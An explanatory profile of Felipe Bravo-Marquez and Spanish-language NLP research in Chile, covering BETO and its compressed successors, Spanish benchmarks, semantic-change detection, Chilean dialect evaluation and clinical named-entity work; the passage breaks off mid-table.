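# Felipe Bravo-Marquez and Spanish-language AI research in Chile

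## Who is Felipe Bravo-Marquez, and what is his role at CENIA and IMFD?

Felipe Bravo-Marquez is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Chile in Santiago. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the design of programs that process or generate human language. He also belongs to two publicly funded research centres, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD). His work, most of it done with students and colleagues, includes Spanish datasets, software for measuring emotion in tweets and bias in NLP programs, and smaller successors to BETO, the Spanish language model that Jorge Pérez's team built at the same university.

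### Santiago, Waikato, Santiago

He completed his training as a computing engineer and an industrial engineer at the University of Chile in 2010 and a master's degree in computer science in 2013, according to *Felipe José Bravo Márquez*, his profile on the website of the National Research and Development Agency (ANID), which distributes state research money in Chile. From 2011 to 2013 he also worked part-time as a research engineer at Yahoo! Labs Latin America. He completed a doctorate in the Machine Learning Group of the University of Waikato in New Zealand in 2017 and stayed on as a research fellow. In 2019 he returned to Santiago for a full-time post, and the University of Chile promoted him to associate professor in August 2024.

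In those years he mainly studied opinion in text. A few early papers deal with tourists' reviews and plagiarism detection, but by his doctorate he had settled on Twitter. One problem he worked on was how to learn which words signal a good or bad mood when nobody has labelled the tweets by hand, and one of his solutions was to use emoticons as labels. This work led to AffectiveTweets, an open-source tool for analysing emotion in tweets. He also co-organised several shared tasks, competitions in which research teams run their programs on the same data. One, part of the SemEval series in 2018, drew nearly 200 participants, according to CENIA's *Felipe Bravo Is Honored with the TWAS-LACREP Young Scientists Award 2022*.

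At Waikato he also studied the Māori words that New Zealanders use when they write English. He and the linguist Andreea Calude supervised Nicole Chan's 2018 honours project on these loanwords in social media and David Trye's 2019 project on Māori borrowings in online science writing. The collaboration also produced a corpus of New Zealand English tweets containing Māori loanwords, and an article on hashtags that mix the two languages. This work gave him some early but limited experience with a language that has few resources, since the tweets were in English with Māori words in them and nobody had to build tools for continuous Māori text.

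### Four terms and one Spanish sentence

A **language model** is a program trained to predict words from their context, which can then be adapted to other tasks. Suppose a restaurant customer writes *El servicio fue lento y la comida llegó fría* ("The service was slow and the food arrived cold"). If the last word is hidden, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, which is high for *fría*, fair for *tarde* (late) and almost zero for *martes* (Tuesday). It should also give *fría* a higher probability than *frío*, because *comida* is feminine. A model of English doesn't have to learn this, because "cold" has only one form. This training needs no human annotation, since the text already contains the right answer.

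A **word embedding** is a list of numbers that stands for a word, placed so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Real lists often run to hundreds of numbers. With two invented numbers per word, *fría* might be (0.9, 0.2), *caliente* (hot) might be (0.8, 0.3) and *martes* (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

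Here *u* · *v* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The result is 0.99 for *fría* (cold) and *caliente* (hot), and 0.32 for *fría* and *martes* (Tuesday). *Fría* and *caliente* score high because people use them in similar contexts. Since an embedding reflects how people use words, it also reflects the prejudices in that usage.

Closeness therefore does not show whether the customer is unhappy. To determine that, a program needs **labelled data**, which here means sentences that someone has marked with the answer, such as "negative". **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. A model already trained on a lot of Spanish may need only a few thousand labelled reviews, while a program starting from nothing would need many more. Language resources include text collections, labelled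 datasets, trained models and tests that other people can reuse.

Much of Bravo-Marquez's research since his return concerns flaws in word embeddings. In 2021 and 2022 he gave a talk called "Tackling Fairness, Change and Polysemy in Word Embeddings" at the Catholic University in Santiago, Imperial College London and IMFD. Polysemy is a problem because a word like *banco*, which means both a bank and a bench, gets only one list of numbers. Word use also changes, so a list computed years ago can be out of date, and he won a state grant for new researchers to work on models that evolve over time. The work on fairness concerns prejudices in embeddings and led to WEFE, a library for measuring and reducing them.

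### Two centres and one paymaster

ANID funds both centres through different programmes. CENIA is a "Basal" centre, and ANID's *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA* lists the Catholic University, the University of Chile, Federico Santa María and Adolfo Ibáñez as its four sponsoring universities. CENIA's second year of operation ran from August 2022 to July 2023, according to its *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024), so it began around August 2021. Its stated purpose is to support a national ecosystem for AI research, development and public understanding. The Catholic University hosted CENIA at first, and CENIA became an independent non-profit corporation during that second year. CENIA says the change gave it more freedom to negotiate the scope, price and intellectual property of each contract.

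A board of seven oversees the centre: one member for each founding university, one for industry, one for the principal researchers, and the director, Álvaro Soto. Its five research lines cover vision and language, neuro-symbolic AI (neural networks combined with explicit reasoning), AI modelled on the brain, machine learning informed by physics, and human-centred AI. The centre also has units for technology transfer, outreach and operations. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) records 94 indexed publications in the centre's third year, against a target of 44. Technology transfer brought in about $644,000, which CENIA put at more than 27% of its base income.

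IMFD is older than CENIA. It dates from 2018 and is funded by ANID's Millennium programme, which supports scientific institutes in many fields. It studies data in general, including its use in politics and public life. Bravo-Marquez's projects there have been varied. Under IMFD agreements, he helped Chile's Supreme Court develop an automatic classifier of rulings in 2020 and 2021, and advised the food company Agrosuper on its production experiments in 2022. In 2024 he consulted for the Inter-American Development Bank on predicting educational alerts.

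A professor can belong to both because membership does not replace the university job. CENIA employs some researchers full-time, while associated researchers keep their professorships elsewhere and bring their students and projects with them. A scientific committee with one member per research line assesses applications to join and coordinates a yearly performance review, which is the main basis for a change of grade.

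Bravo-Marquez has risen from associated researcher to principal researcher at CENIA. In 2022 he was an associated researcher in the "Deep Learning for Vision and Language" line, and a headline from his department dates his move to principal researcher to March 2024. CENIA's report on the year to July 2023 already shows him leading the line with Domingo Mery, but it came out in March 2024 and probably reflects the new appointment. The following report pairs him with Iván Sipirán instead, while ANID's sheet of December 2024 still lists Mery with him among the principal researchers and Sipirán among the young ones. Bravo-Marquez was still a principal researcher in August 2025. At IMFD, bylines from 2021 and 2023 list him as a young researcher, and by 2025 he was listed simply as a researcher.

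Bravo-Marquez leads the line, but not all of CENIA's language work. The line's eight associated researchers in 2024 included people who work on medical images, transport and software teaching. CENIA names Carlos Aspillaga, one of its full-time researchers, as leader of the translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, two indigenous languages of Chile. Aspillaga and Soto also directed the centre's first GPT-style model. CENIA also credits Bravo-Marquez by name with helping to work out a cooperation model with an outside innovation centre, and through it CENIA joined WAITRO, a world association of industrial and technological research organisations.

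### Teaching, students and software

He has a third position, inside the university. In a November 2024 headline, the Faculty of Physical and Mathematical Sciences (the engineering faculty) announced him as director of its Data and Artificial Intelligence Initiative (IDIA). IDIA offers a master's degree in data science and diploma courses, recruits academics jointly with other parts of the faculty, and takes part in school visits.

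Whether he still directs it is a little less certain. ANID lists the directorship as current on a profile whose student entries run into 2026. But in March 2026 he was the first of 50 signatories of Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria's *Carta abierta a las candidaturas a la Rectoría* (2026), a collectively written open letter on AI to the candidates for rector. He signed as "associate professor" and listed IDIA and his department as affiliations, without mentioning the directorship. Two heads of laboratories signed as directors, but most signatories gave only a department and a rank, so the omission is weak evidence that he had left the post.

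He is a founding member of ReLeLa (Representations for Learning and Language), the computer science department's NLP group, where he does much of his day-to-day research. The group also does outreach, including a series of films and discussions about AI, organized with CENIA, that more than 300 students attended in the first three days.

Much of Bravo-Marquez's record is supervision. ANID lists six doctoral students, two of whom finished in 2023, and twenty master's students, two of them at Waikato. He co-supervised five of the six doctoral students. His supervision matters when assigning credit, because several of the resources he is credited with began as student work, and the student is often the first author.

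By contrast, he leads DashAI, a free, open-source platform that lets people who do not program explore and clean a dataset, train machine-learning models on it, compare the results and look for explanations of them. ANID's profile of Claudia López, a computer scientist at the University of Chile and a principal researcher at CENIA, describes her as co-lead. In 2022 the two applied for a state grant with Sipirán and Andrés Carvallo of CENIA, and in 2025 the project won money from Fondef, a public fund for applied research.

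He often lectures to people outside the field, mostly in Spanish. By the end of 2022, the classes on his YouTube channel had more than 75,000 views. In 2023 and 2024 he gave a talk called "A Tour through the Language Models: from Shannon to GPT-4" in Santiago, Concepción, Pucón and Valdivia. He has also explained language models to linguists, in a pub, and at a workshop on indigenous languages. He is a regular source for the technology pages of the newspaper *El Mercurio*.

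### What CENIA paid for and what it lists

Research centres have to show results to the agency that funds them, and their annual reports include whatever their members have done. CENIA's reports do identify some direct spending. The centre pays full-time researchers, postdoctoral fellows and engineers. In its third year, it bought a server for $184,365 and about $40,000 of equipment to connect its processors, so that it could train large language models. Its 2023 accounts list about 1,152 million pesos in salaries and 481 million in professional fees, but they sort costs by type, so readers can't tell how much went to a given professor or paper.

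In its report for the year to July 2023, CENIA singled out two publications from its vision and language research line: MUSIB, a benchmark for programs that fill gaps in musical scores, and RiverText, a library that updates word embeddings as new text streams in. Both are on Bravo-Marquez's publication list. Neither entry includes a budget, so we can safely conclude only that CENIA counts the work as its output. CENIA may have paid for some of it, through a stipend or computer time, but the reports don't show whether it did.

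When DashAI won a Fondef grant in mid-2025, his department, his faculty, IMFD and CENIA each published the news. CENIA's headline counted the project as one of two grants that it had won, although the money came from Fondef. López's profile mentions CENIA's "support" without specifying what kind.

His best-known prize is the 2022 TWAS-LACREP Young Scientists Award, which he won in engineering sciences. The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) gives it each year, through its regional office, to young researchers in Latin America and the Caribbean. He was recognised for his contributions to NLP, his open-source software, the international competitions he had organised and his public teaching. ANID also mentioned the number of citations to his papers, WEFE, and a competition on detecting changes in the meaning of Spanish words. CENIA listed the award first among its scientific distinctions for the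 year and attributed it to UNESCO, which supports TWAS but is a separate body. Most of the work behind the prize is older than CENIA. AffectiveTweets and the emotion competitions date from his time at Waikato, and WEFE appeared in 2020. The main exception is the Spanish competition, held early in 2022.

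## Which Spanish language models and tests has he helped to build?

Much of this work builds on Jorge Pérez's BETO, although Bravo-Marquez is not one of its authors. BETO is a Spanish version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 in English, Chinese and a multilingual version trained on more than 100 languages. Cañete, Chaperon and colleagues trained BETO on about 3 billion words from Wikipedia, film subtitles, TED talks, news, and United Nations and government documents. They describe the training in *Spanish Pre-trained BERT Model and Evaluation Data* (2023), a paper that dates from a 2020 workshop. Google provided processors, the company Adereso supported the training of one version, and IMFD paid for part of the work.

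After fine-tuning, BETO beat the best published scores of multilingual BERT on most Spanish tasks. On inference, where a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another, it got 82.0% right, compared with 78.5% for multilingual BERT. Its lead at finding names was about one point. Results on answering questions about a passage were mixed. The team suspected the data, because in one machine-translated training set, nearly half of the 81,000 examples had a mismatch between the answer and its marked position in the text. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with five times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already did better on inference, at 85.6%. But BETO was the only model trained solely on Spanish for a surprisingly long time, according to *Lessons learned from the evaluation of Spanish Language Models* (2022).

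BETO has 110 million parameters, which take up about 440 megabytes at four bytes each. That is a lot for a phone. A website that has to respond immediately must also do all the model's calculations for every sentence.

### Smaller versions of BETO

BETO represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers, which its 12 layers adjust in turn. Each layer has about 12 × 768², or 7.1 million, parameters, so the 12 layers have about 85 million. The table that holds the first list for each of the 31,000 word pieces has another 24 million.

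ALBETO copies the design of ALBERT, a lighter English relative of BERT. It stores one layer and runs it 12 times, which cuts the layers' parameters from 85 million to 7.1 million. Its table holds only 128 numbers per word piece, about 4 million in all, and a small extra step expands each list to 768. A few other parts bring the total to 12 million parameters.

In *ALBETO and DistilBETO* (2022), José Cañete, Donoso and colleagues trained five Spanish language models, ranging from 5 million to 223 million parameters, on the same text as BETO. Each took between 42 and 71 days to train on a single Google processor. Cañete, who was also first author on BETO, led the work, and Bravo-Marquez was the third of five authors.

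DistilBETO, from the same paper, has 67 million parameters and 6 layers instead of 12. The team trained it to imitate BETO's outputs.

Sharing a layer saves memory but not time, because the computer still has to run the layer 12 times. In the table below, the arithmetic column is a rough estimate based on the number and width of the layers, with BETO set to 1. The scores come from Cañete and colleagues, who use F1 for names and questions. F1 combines the share of the correct answers that a program finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

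| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic per word | Names (F1) | Paraphrases (% right) | Questions, SQAC (F1) | Average, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO (with capitals) | 110M | 1 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| DistilBETO | 67M | 0.5 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 64.4 | 73.2 |
| ALBETO tiny | 5M | 0.05 | 75.1 | 80.2 | 59.3 | 70.9 |
| ALBETO base | 12M | 1 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| ALBETO large | 18M | 3.6 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
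| ALBETO xlarge | 59M | 14 | 82.3 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| ALBETO xxlarge | 223M | 28 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

The largest ALBETO had the best scores for sorting news by topic, recognising paraphrases, inference, and two of the three question sets. According to the paper's abstract, it also had the best score on the third question set, XQuAD, but the detailed results show that the second-largest version did, with 80.2 to the largest's 79.1. I don't think these wins matter much.

 

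The winning model has twice as many parameters as BETO and needs perhaps 28 times as much computation, but it leads on paraphrases by only 0.05 points, or one pair of sentences in 2,000. ALBETO base is more useful because it reaches nearly 98% of BETO's average score with about a ninth of the parameters.

BETO stayed ahead at finding names and tagging parts of speech, probably because the ALBETO models convert all text to lower case, which removes the capitals that begin Spanish names. BETO's lower-case version scores 83.8 on names, slightly below the largest ALBETO.

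DistilBETO performed worst for its size. It has more than five times as many parameters as ALBETO base but scored lower on every dataset except the one for news topics. It should, however, run about twice as fast.

### Distillation, and Speedy Gonzales

Distillation means training a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Bravo-Marquez supervised Cañete's thesis on the subject, and the slides by Cañete López (2023), in *Light and Fast Language Models for Spanish Through Compression Techniques*, include a good example for one of the tasks. A news item reports that Wall Street rose in the morning, helped by stable bonds and by better results than expected at Microsoft. The program must file it under markets, corporate news, economics or government. With invented probabilities, one step of training might look like this:

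| | Markets | Corporate | Economics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (*p*) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Student before (*q*) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student after | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A common way to measure the student's error, or loss, is to add up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the four categories:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.20) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.204

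The loss would be zero if the two rows matched. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise its scores for markets and corporate news and lower the other two, and in this example the loss falls to 0.069. A human label would be just "markets". The teacher's probabilities also show that corporate news is a reasonable second choice and government is not, so the student learns more from each example.

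DistilBETO is a general model distilled from BETO that users then fine-tune for their own tasks. Speedy Gonzales is a collection of small models based on ALBETO, each distilled for one task. For the thesis, Cañete first compared the ALBETO models with other public Spanish models on six tasks. They did about as well as other models of similar speed, which fits the estimate above that sharing parameters made them smaller but not faster. Running fewer layers does save time but lowers accuracy, and distillation can recover some of that loss.

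No single model was best at everything, so the comparison also affects the choice of teacher. Based on the 2022 scores, BETO would be the natural teacher for names and parts of speech, and one of the larger ALBETO models for the other four tasks. A slow teacher is not much of a problem, since users only run the student, but someone who wants to find names and also sort documents needs two models. Cañete and Bravo-Marquez published the Speedy Gonzales paper in 2024.

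### Testing what a model knows about sentences

Good Spanish tests were also scarce. Of the four question-answering datasets in the ALBETO study, only SQAC was originally written in Spanish, and the rest were translated from English.

Bravo-Marquez had earlier co-organised "Affect in Tweets", a 2018 SemEval competition that used labelled tweets in Spanish, English and Arabic. Programs had to work out which emotions a tweet expressed and how strongly. Saif Mohammad, of Canada's National Research Council, led the project.

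In 2022 he and eight co-authors introduced two larger collections of tests, Spanish SentEval and Spanish DiscoEval, in *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (Araujo, Carvallo et al., 2022). They modelled the collections on English ones of the same names. Unlike in fine-tuning, the researchers leave the language model unchanged. They take the list of numbers it produces for a sentence and train a small classifier on those numbers alone, to see whether the numbers already contain the information the test requires.

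SentEval covers single sentences and pairs: whether a film review is favourable, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a verb is in the past tense. DiscoEval is about how sentences fit together, and has five groups of tasks:

- In the position task, the researchers take five consecutive sentences and move one to the front, and the program must say where it belongs. One example, from a thesis on silica nanoparticles, opens with a finding that should come after the statement of the aim.
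- The ordering task asks whether two sentences are in the right order.
- For coherence, the program must detect whether someone has swapped one of six sentences for a stranger.
- Another task is to tell a newspaper subheading from the body of the article.
- The last is to name the relation between two parts of a text, such as background or condition.

Some of the material comes from thesis abstracts at two Chilean universities, the Catholic University and the University of Chile, but the tests are for Spanish in general. His datasets of Chilean Spanish and clinical text come from other projects.

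Multilingual BERT had the best score in four of the five DiscoEval groups. It scored 63.5% on coherence, against 60.9% for BETO, and 51.1% on relations, against 47.8%. A Spanish model called BERTIN was narrowly ahead in the subheading task. Araujo and colleagues concluded that training on many languages had given multilingual BERT richer representations. Its lead over BETO is surprising because BETO was probably trained on more Spanish. *Lessons learned* lists 3 billion words for BETO and 0.7 billion for multilingual BERT, apparently counting only its Spanish text.

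Still, the margins are small and no model did well. On the ordering task, multilingual BERT scored 58.0% and BETO 57.5%, while guessing would score about 50%. On the position task, which had five possible answers, the best score was 43.2%. BETO was also the best at classifying single sentences, and it had beaten multilingual BERT on most tasks after fine-tuning. The finding is therefore about what a classifier can extract from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, and it is only part of the evidence on whether a region needs its own models.

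### Words that changed their meaning

Bravo-Marquez helped organise *LSCDiscovery* (Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Marquez and Schlechtweg, 2022), the first shared task on detecting changes in the meanings of Spanish words. For example, *servidor* meant a servant in the nineteenth century and now often means a computer server. Frank Zamora-Reina was the paper's first author, and Dominik Schlechtweg works at the University of Stuttgart, which supplied the annotation software.

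The organisers collected about 13 million words of text from 1810 to 1906, mostly old books, and 22 million from 1994 to 2020, including TED talks, news commentary and parliamentary debates. They chose 100 words, 15 known or likely to have changed meaning and 85 at random, and drew 20 sentences per word from each period. Twelve native speakers from Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Spain and Venezuela made about 62,000 judgments, rating pairs of sentences from 1 to 4, where 4 means that the word has the same meaning in both. Agreement was moderate, and the organisers dropped 20 words on which the annotators disagreed too much.

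A program grouped the sentences so that uses with high scores fell together, and the organisers treated each group as a sense. They measured change by comparing how common each sense was in the two periods. If *P* is the old mix of senses, *Q* the modern one and *M* their average, then

change = √(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*))

Each sum has the same form as the distillation loss. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the word shares no senses between the two periods. Suppose all 20 old uses of *servidor* mean "servant" and 3 of the 20 modern uses still do. Then *P* is (1, 0), *Q* is (0.15, 0.85), and the change is 0.82, the same value the organisers report for this word.

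The competition had two phases. In the first, six teams ranked 4,385 words by how much they had changed, without knowing which ones the organisers would check. In the second, seven teams had to say whether each of 60 words had gained or lost a sense, and could see the sentences the annotators had judged.

A team called GlossReader won both phases. In the first, its ranking had a correlation of 0.735 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. An older method, which computes one embedding of each word per period and measures the distance between them, reached 0.543. The *LSCDiscovery* abstract in the ACL Anthology, the field's online library, also gives 0.735 as the best score in the second phase, but this seems to be a mistake, since the paper's own results show an F1 of 0.716. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "changed" would have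 scored 0.636.

GlossReader's builders trained the program, which performed best, to distinguish word senses by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa on labelled English sentences and dictionary definitions. They applied it to Spanish without further training, so the Spanish contribution here was the test.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

These models are old by now, but people still build on BETO. JuanC513 fine-tuned it to pick out terms in texts about the prostate (*beto-ner-prostata-bs8*), and gpancardo fine-tuned it to detect personal data (*beto-pii*). Nikte1 trained a mockery classifier (*modelo-beto-burla*) on only about 230 texts. The prostate and mockery models use version 5 of the Transformers software library, so they date from around 2026. They are small projects, with 34 and 44 downloads in a month. There is less evidence that the lighter models are still in use. An older copy of DistilBETO's download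 page on Hugging Face (*distilbert-base-spanish-uncased*) shows 1,193 downloads in a month.

Newer models of the same kind do better on some tests but not all. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish model with 150 million parameters, built at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The team trained a multilingual model on about 6 trillion words and word pieces, then adapted it into the Spanish one with another 615 billion, half of them Spanish. The Spanish model scores 91.9 on paraphrases and 82.2 on SQAC questions, both better than BETO and the largest ALBETO. It scores 87.8 on names and 95.6 on news topics, slightly below BETO's 88.2 and 96.7. The set-ups differ, so a gap of one point means little. Still, training on thousands of times more text has brought only small gains on these tests, which may no longer separate good models from very good ones.

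General-purpose chat models can attempt the same tasks without fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025), Mistral-7B got the best Spanish score on paraphrases, 68.9%. It has nearly 600 times as many parameters as ALBETO base, which scored 88.0%, but ALBETO base had labelled examples to learn from and Mistral-7B had none. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than Mistral-7B and would probably do much better. Developers now have other tests for large models, such as *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking for varieties of Spanish and the languages of Spain and Latin America. Its contributors include universities in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, but no Chilean institution.

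The data on changes of meaning has stayed useful longer than the models. Liétard and Loiseau (2025), in *CALE*, used it as their Spanish test for programs that tell word senses apart. Their models, fine-tuned only on English, matched or beat a model trained on several languages in tests outside English, much as GlossReader did well in 2022. In the research that *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reviews, chat models had not become the main tool for this task. In a 2025 comparison, ChatGPT looked promising, but models like BERT still did better, especially on small changes over short periods. Newer chat models may now do as well.

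## What has he done for Chilean Spanish and Chilean data?

BETO's training text came from encyclopaedia articles, subtitles, news and official documents, which few people write the way Chileans talk. Chileans ask *¿cachái?* ("get it?"), with a verb ending, *-ái*, that is rare in most other countries, where the form would be *cachas*. *Bombilla* means a light bulb in Spain and a drinking straw in Chile. *Weón* can be an insult or a friendly word for a mate, and people spell it in several ways.

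Programs can misread each of these words for a different reason. Models like BERT split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the pieces of *cachái* have probably rarely appeared together in the training data. *Bombilla* is a familiar word, but a model may have learned the wrong meaning for Chile. *Weón* is a problem for programs that detect abuse. Even *robertuito cl2 hate speech*, a detector made for Chilean Spanish, can misclassify colloquial speech that is full of swearing but not hateful. It also works less well on other varieties of Spanish.

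### How well do models know Chilean Spanish?

In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* ("It's the same but not the same"), Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on seven varieties of Spanish. Bravo-Marquez was not involved. The team wrote 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary, and told the model to answer as a native of a particular region. In one question, the model had to choose between *levantarse* and *pararse* for standing up. A right answer earned one point. For a wrong answer, the team deducted a fraction of a point equal to the share of the options that were correct, so mistakes on easy questions lost more.

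When answering as a Chilean, GPT-4o got 24 of the 30 questions right and missed only one of the ten on vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B got 14 right and missed eight of the vocabulary questions. After penalties, GPT-4o had 20.4 points and Llama had 5.8. Llama lost about half a point per mistake, so about half the options were correct on the questions it missed, and 14 right answers may be little better than guessing. When answering as a Spaniard, GPT-4o got 29 right and Llama got 19.

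All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain. They averaged 16.6 correct answers for Chilean Spanish, slightly more than for any other Latin American variety. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores and the amount of text from each region in CEREAL, a collection of Spanish web pages. They warn that 30 questions is a small number.

Newer models have since replaced all nine. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested GPT-4o again along with nine newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. Kawasaki checked their answers against VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked the words common in each country.

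In the multiple-choice part, the model had to pick every word that a person from a given country would use for something. The score corrects for lucky guesses. According to VARILEX, for example, Argentines call a car *auto*, *automóvil* or *coche*, and the other three options are *carro*, *concho* and *máquina*. A model that picks *auto* and *coche* shares two words with the key, out of three that appear in either list, which is an overlap of 2/3. Picking two words at random would give an overlap of about 1/4. The adjusted score is therefore

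(2/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.56

A perfect answer scores 1, and anything below chance counts as 0.

All ten models scored lowest on Chilean words, between 0.125 and 0.152, while the average for Spain was 0.380. The Chilean scores were close to the 0.137 that a baseline got across all countries by ticking the first few options. Chile has the fourth-largest share of CEREAL, so a shortage of text doesn't obviously explain the low scores. Kawasaki suggests that the distance between Chilean and Spanish vocabulary matters more, and that the words linguists record may differ from the ones people write online.

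These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. GPT-4o got nine of ten Chilean vocabulary questions right in 2025, but on Kawasaki's yes-or-no questions it scored 0.406 for Chile and at least 0.612 for every other country. The ten models also have almost the same multiple-choice scores for Chile, although their overall scores range from 0.210 to 0.346. If Chilean words were simply harder, the better models should still have scored higher. A fault in the Chilean part of the answer key would explain both oddities, and Kawasaki accepts that annotation errors may have contributed to the gaps between countries. Both studies suggest that models know Chilean Spanish less well than the Spanish of Spain, but Chilean speakers should check the key before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

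### A language model as judge

Testing vocabulary is fairly easy because there is a list of right answers. Scoring whether a whole reply makes sense to a Chilean is harder, and having people read thousands of replies is expensive. Many researchers therefore use LLM-as-a-judge, in which one large language model (LLM) grades the output of another.

The judge may also get the dialect wrong. For example, *me da lata ir* means "I can't be bothered to go" in Chile, but in Spain *dar la lata* means to pester someone. A model asked to explain the Chilean phrase may therefore answer that the speaker is going to pester somebody, and a judge that makes the same mistake could mark this as correct. Kawasaki's results support this concern, since many of the models had similar strengths and weaknesses. On the yes-or-no questions, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini across the 21 countries had a rank correlation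 of 0.87.

Bravo-Marquez supervised a master's thesis on this problem, *Adaptación de LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The student produced test items semi-automatically, and native Chilean speakers checked them and accepted 87%. The method saves a lot of writing, but Chileans still need to check the items because, at that rate, about 13% would have to be repaired or discarded.

The student then compared language models' verdicts with those of Chilean speakers. According to the abstract, the results were promising and the adapted judge was consistent with what speakers perceived. The thesis also sets out guidelines for when the method works. The 87% describes the test items, not the judge's accuracy. For anyone who wants to use the method, how often the judge agrees with Chileans matters more.

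### Attitudes, and a model called Tulio

Jorge Ortiz Fuentes, another of his master's students, worked on how Chileans criticise each other. Ordinary sentiment analysis would label both *El ministro miente* ("The minister is lying") and *El ministro no se la puede* ("The minister isn't up to it") as negative. Linguists who study "attitude" would separate them, because the first is about honesty and the second is about ability. The second is also a Chilean idiom, which a program trained on other varieties of Spanish could easily miss.

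In his thesis, *Can machines analyze discourse beyond sentiment analysis?*, Ortiz Fuentes (2024) built the first public collection of Chilean Spanish texts annotated for attitude. Three expert linguists first marked groups of words built around a noun, then labelled the kind of attitude and, for judgments of people, the type and subtype. Bravo-Marquez and Beatriz Quiroz co-supervised the thesis, and IMFD funded part of the work.

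Ortiz then trained programs to do the same job. BERT-type models were best at the broad categories of attitude, with an F1 of 0.510. LSTM networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, were best at types of judgment (0.579) and subtypes (0.392). Large language models given only a few examples did worse than either. None of the programs matched the linguists, so the collection is probably more useful now than the programs trained on it.

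Ortiz also made *Tulio*, a BERT model for Chilean Spanish. He built the version on his own Hugging Face account by training BETO further on Spanish books and a small collection of Chilean text, in two passes. Further training usually keeps the original model's list of word pieces, so *cachái* would still be split into pieces, but the model has more chances to learn what they mean together. He did not filter the texts, and warns that the model may have absorbed unwanted ideological content.

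Ortiz published another version, *tulio-chilean-spanish-bert* (2023), under the computer science department's account, DCC UChile. Bravo-Marquez was supervising Ortiz's thesis at the time, but this isn't enough to credit him with the model. The account shows Ortiz as the only contributor, and on his own version Ortiz thanked the department and ReLeLa for the use of their servers.

Few people seem to use Tulio. On one list of the department's models at Hugging Face, it had 22 downloads and Patana, a second BERT for Chilean Spanish, had 21, while the two versions of BETO had about 85,000 and 248,000. BETO is older and serves the whole Spanish-speaking world, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Most developers apparently prefer to start with a general Spanish model and fine-tune it on their own examples. Ortiz has kept going, and in early 2025 he published *tulio-modernbert-spanish*,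 which uses a newer design.

People outside the group also collect Chilean Spanish data. *Detección de discursos de odio en redes sociales chilenas* (2023), a thesis from Federico Santa María Technical University, introduced a set of 4,572 Chilean tweets for research on hate speech.

### Schools and elections

Some of Bravo-Marquez's work uses Chilean data but isn't about the dialect. In *Interventions Recommendation*, Muñoz and Bravo-Marquez (2021) tried to recommend ways of helping Chilean pupils with special needs. Their program used the pupil's diagnosis, professionals' written comments about the pupil, and the other interventions those professionals had already chosen. If the training data record what professionals decided and not how the pupils got on, the program will reproduce the professionals' habits, which may or may not be best for the child.

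He also co-wrote *A Comparative Analysis of Offensive Discourse* (2024), which compares Twitter and WhatsApp during Chile's 2021 presidential campaign. Counting offensive messages in a Chilean campaign depends on how one interprets Chilean Spanish, since a word like *weón* can be an insult or a friendly form of address.

### Waiting lists

The medical work is a collaboration with Jocelyn Dunstan, an applied mathematician. Her group at the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling, which included Pablo Báez, Fabián Villena and Matías Rojas, set out to create the first annotated collection of Chilean clinical text. The resulting Chilean Waiting List corpus consists of real diagnoses from the public health system, in which people have marked diseases, body parts and other items of interest. The group's page does not list Bravo-Marquez as a member, but he worked on the modelling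 and supervised students. According to ANID, he and Dunstan jointly supervised Rojas's master's degree, from 2020 to 2022, and Villena's doctorate, which began in 2022.

Finding such items in a text is called named entity recognition. The usual method gives each word a single label, which is a problem for **nested entities**, where one entity is inside another. In *fractura de cadera derecha* ("fracture of the right hip"), the whole phrase is a disease and *cadera derecha* is a body part, so the word *cadera* needs two labels. A hospital that wants to count both fractures and hip problems needs a program that finds both entities.

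Several teams had designed complicated models for this. Rojas, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2022), in *Simple Yet Powerful*, went back to a much simpler idea that others had overlooked. They trained a separate program for each type of entity and put the answers together:

| | fractura | de | cadera | derecha |
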